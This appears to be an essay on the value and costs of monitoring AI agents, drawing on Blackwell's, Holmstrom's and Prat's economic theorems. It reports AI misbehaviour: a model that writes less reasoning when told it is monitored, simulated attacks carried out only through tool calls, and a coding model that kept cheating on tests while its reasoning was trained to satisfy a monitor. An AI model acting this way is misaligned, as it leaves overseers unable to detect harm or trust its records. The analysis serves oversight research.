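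Fast detection matters even when the harm is not instantaneous. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Stopping that agent after ten minutes would have prevented most of the exposure. Even a late verdict from a monitor can help people repair the damage or prevent the next incident, and AISI counts working out afterward what happened in an incident as part of oversight.

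Holding every action for a check slows the agent down. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra instead pages people who can stop a job. This is less disruptive than having them approve each step, but the agent may continue while they read the alert. If an action is irreversible, even a short delay in responding can make the monitor useless.

### Blackwell's theorem and its assumptions

If reading a record took no resources, it might seem that an overseer could only gain from it. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell supports this under certain conditions. He compared experiments, meaning procedures whose results depend on an unknown fact. One experiment is at least as informative as another if someone who has only its results can reproduce the other's by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that such an experiment is at least as good for every decision, whatever the consequences of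 each choice and the initial probabilities. The converse also holds, so an experiment that is at least as good for every decision is at least as informative.

The two monitors in the example satisfy this condition. If we randomly cancel 11% of the flags from the monitor with 90% detection, then randomly flag 0.6% of the remaining runs, we get 80% detection and 5% false alarms, the same as the monitor that reads only the output. For yes-or-no questions like this one, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, as Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

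Many monitors cannot be ranked this way. A monitor with 90% detection and 20% false alarms has a lower expected cost per run than the output monitor when harm costs 1,000 (2.04 against 2.29), but a higher one when harm costs 500 (1.54 against 1.29). In theory, adding a record to what the overseer already has avoids this problem, because the overseer can ignore the new record.

That argument assumes that the overseer uses the record optimally, but real monitors may not. The monitor that Howe and Carroll studied approved a violation after reading the agent's excuses for it. If tests show that a monitor makes worse decisions with the record than without it, the overseer should withhold the record from that monitor or train the monitor to use it better.

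Blackwell's theorem also assumes that reading the record does not change how the agent behaves or what it writes. This holds when someone reads an old log for the first time, but it may fail for a model that knows about the monitoring. Telling earlier models about it only slightly raised their control over their reasoning. But according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls. If monitoring changes the record in this way, the theorem no longer guarantees a gain.

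### Rewarding an agent on more than its results

Economists have studied the case where the agent responds to how someone uses the information. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an owner who hires a worker but can't see how hard he works. She can base his pay on the result, but the result also depends on luck, and the worker dislikes both effort and risk. In a numerical example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine is likely to run. Under the best contract based only on running time, he works half as hard as he would if the owner could observe his effort.

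The owner might also receive another signal, such as which component failed. Write o for the result, z for the signal and a for the worker's effort, and let f(o,z;a) be the probability of o and z at that level of effort. The signal adds nothing about effort beyond the result if

f(o,z;a) = g(o,z) · h(o,a)

for some functions g and h. Effort appears only in h, so once the owner knows the result, each value of the signal is equally likely at every level of effort. This is the counterpart of I(Y;Z|X,O) = 0, with effort as the target.

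Holmstrom proved that a contract using the signal can make both the owner and the worker better off exactly when this condition fails. Even a very noisy signal helps if it costs nothing to obtain and use. For example, if some breakdowns come from a part that the repairman can't maintain, knowing which part failed lets the owner stop penalizing him for bad luck. Holmstrom's proof assumes that the worker has a single best level of effort under the original contract, an assumption he acknowledged was hard to verify in general.

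A developer who rewards a model for passing tests has a similar problem, since the tests don't always show how the model passed them. A record that distinguishes a real solution from hard-coded answers would satisfy Holmstrom's condition for a useful signal. But the theorem may not justify adding the record to the training reward, because it relies on features of human work that model training may lack.

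In Holmstrom's theory, monitoring is valuable partly because the worker dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk. The owner can charge such an agent a fixed fee and let him keep whatever his work produces, which gives him every reason to make the right effort. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it resembles this case more than Holmstrom's. But this arrangement requires a reward equal to the true value of the work. Developers often can't measure that value, which gives them a different reason from Holmstrom's to want a record of the agent's intermediate states.

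The repairman can also affect which component appears to have failed only through his work, whereas a model writes its own reasoning. Training can make that reasoning look better while the cheating continues, as happened when Anwar and colleagues rewarded a coding model for satisfying a monitor. The reasoning is then no longer a useful signal of the model's behavior.

Holmstrom suggests that an owner can save money on information by investigating a worker only after bad results or by checking at random, but neither method transfers easily to AI agents. If the signal is very accurate and the penalties are heavy enough, even a tiny chance of a check will make the worker choose the right effort. A model that doesn't anticipate penalties has no such reason to change its behavior, so checking one run in ten prevents about a tenth of the harm that checking every run would. Investigating only bad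 results would also miss an agent that passes its tests by cheating. Random checks are still useful for estimating how often an agent misbehaves.

### When observation encourages conformity

Holmstrom's worker responds to pay, while the agent in Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) wants to appear competent. Prat finds that observing this agent's actions can make the observer worse off.

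Prat's example can be retold with an adviser who recommends either a bold option or a safe one. Each option is right half the time. Half of all advisers are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A bad adviser's hunch is no better than a coin toss. A good adviser's hunch is always correct when the bold option is right, but no better than a coin toss when the safe one is. A hunch in favor of the bold option is therefore a sign of ability, since 60% of advisers who have one are good, compared with 33% of those whose hunch favors the safe option.

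If the client learns only whether the advice was right, an adviser looks best by following the hunch and is right in 5 of 8 cases. Now suppose the client also sees which option the adviser recommended and believes that advisers follow their hunches. The table gives her probability that the adviser is good.

| Recommendation | Bold option was right | Safe option was right |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2/3 | 1/2 |
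| Safe | 0 | 1/2 |

Recommending the bold option never makes an adviser look worse and sometimes makes them look better, so an adviser whose hunch favors the safe option will recommend the bold one anyway. The client therefore can't be right to believe that advisers follow their hunches. In every stable outcome, the recommendation doesn't depend on the hunch, so the advice is right only half the time and the client learns nothing about the adviser's ability.

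This problem arises only when one recommendation is a much better sign of ability than the other. Otherwise, advisers follow their hunches even when the client can see their choices, and seeing those choices helps her judge the advisers. *Costly transparency* (2012) adds that when people already expect strongly enough that one option is right, it is never best for the client to observe both the action and its consequences.

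Prat concludes that an intention to act should stay hidden until its consequences are visible. But when an AI agent is about to do something irreversible, an overseer needs to see the intention first. The two goals conflict less if the developer uses plans to stop harmful actions but not to train the model or choose between versions of it, because the monitor's verdicts then can't give an advantage to versions that write acceptable plans and act differently.

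Keeping the two uses apart takes discipline. Prat points out that the cases where the client should have promised not to look at the action are exactly those where she benefits most from looking afterward. A developer who finds a bad plan in the reasoning is similarly tempted to train against it.

AI agents most resemble Prat's adviser when developers repeatedly select models whose reasoning looks good. The comparison is weaker for a single run of a finished model, which has no career to protect, though some models evidently respond to monitoring anyway. In Prat's model, monitoring leads the adviser to make worse decisions, whereas a monitored AI agent might make the same decisions but write a less informative record.

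### What monitoring costs

The clearest published figures on cost are for computation, although they mostly concern a simpler task than monitoring whole agent runs. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations. An early version added 23% to computing costs, while a later one added only about 1%. The later version screens every exchange with a small, fast check, and only the few that seem risky go on to a more demanding analysis. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes the cost as significant but gives no figure.

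Running a first check that uses less compute can lower detection, because the second monitor never sees the harmful runs that the first check lets through. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful runs it sees, together they catch 81%. In the example with harm at 1,000, the extra missed runs add about 0.9 in expected harm per run compared with using the second monitor on every run, assuming the false alarm rate stays the same. The first check is worthwhile only if it saves more than that in computing costs. Developers can also use extra computation in the agent itself, for instance by choosing a smaller model and having it reason for longer, which Guan and colleagues found makes it easier to monitor.

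More detailed logs cost more to store. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose AI agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. They argue that keeping every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractical, and that the data is often spread across companies that don't share it. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-stakes uses. They also point to network security, where engineers may log only one data packet in 1,000. That is enough to measure traffic, but an overseer who read one agent run in 1,000 would almost always miss a single disastrous run.

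False alarms create work for people. If the agent in the example completed 100,000 runs a day, the monitor with the record would flag 5,850 of them, and 4,950 of those flags would be wrong. Reviewing them all at a cost of 5 each would still be worthwhile, but only if the reviewers stayed accurate. If they missed 30% of the harmful runs they reviewed, the value of the record would fall from about 1 to 0.7 per run. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day. They add that reviewing the bank's agents requires subject expertise, for example to tell a defensible credit decision from a discriminatory one. Such reviews could cost far more than 5 each.

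The loss of privacy is harder to measure. A full log of the bank's agents would expose clients' identity documents and credit histories to every reviewer with access to it. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy rules built into the format of agent logs from the start, covering what the logs contain, who can read them and how long companies keep them.

A theorem in Blackwell's earlier paper, *Comparison of Experiments*, shows that for decisions about a given set of possibilities, the relative likelihood of the evidence under each possibility is as useful as the evidence itself. An overseer interested only in whether a run was harmful could therefore, in principle, store an accurate probability of harm and delete the log. But real monitors' probabilities are often inaccurate, and the overseer could not go back to the log to answer questions they thought of later. For example, METR could not have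 investigated the motives of OpenAI's agents using only a list of risk scores.

AISI links the need for monitoring to an agent's access and the stakes of its task, which together determine how much harm it could do. Restricting the agent's access is therefore an alternative to monitoring. If a sandbox reduced the cost of a harmful run from 1,000 to 10, the record in the example would be worth nothing. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted, while monitoring is meant to catch the others. Overseers are least able to estimate the frequency and cost of these unpredicted failures, so a calculation like the one in the example is least reliable when the case for monitoring depends on them.
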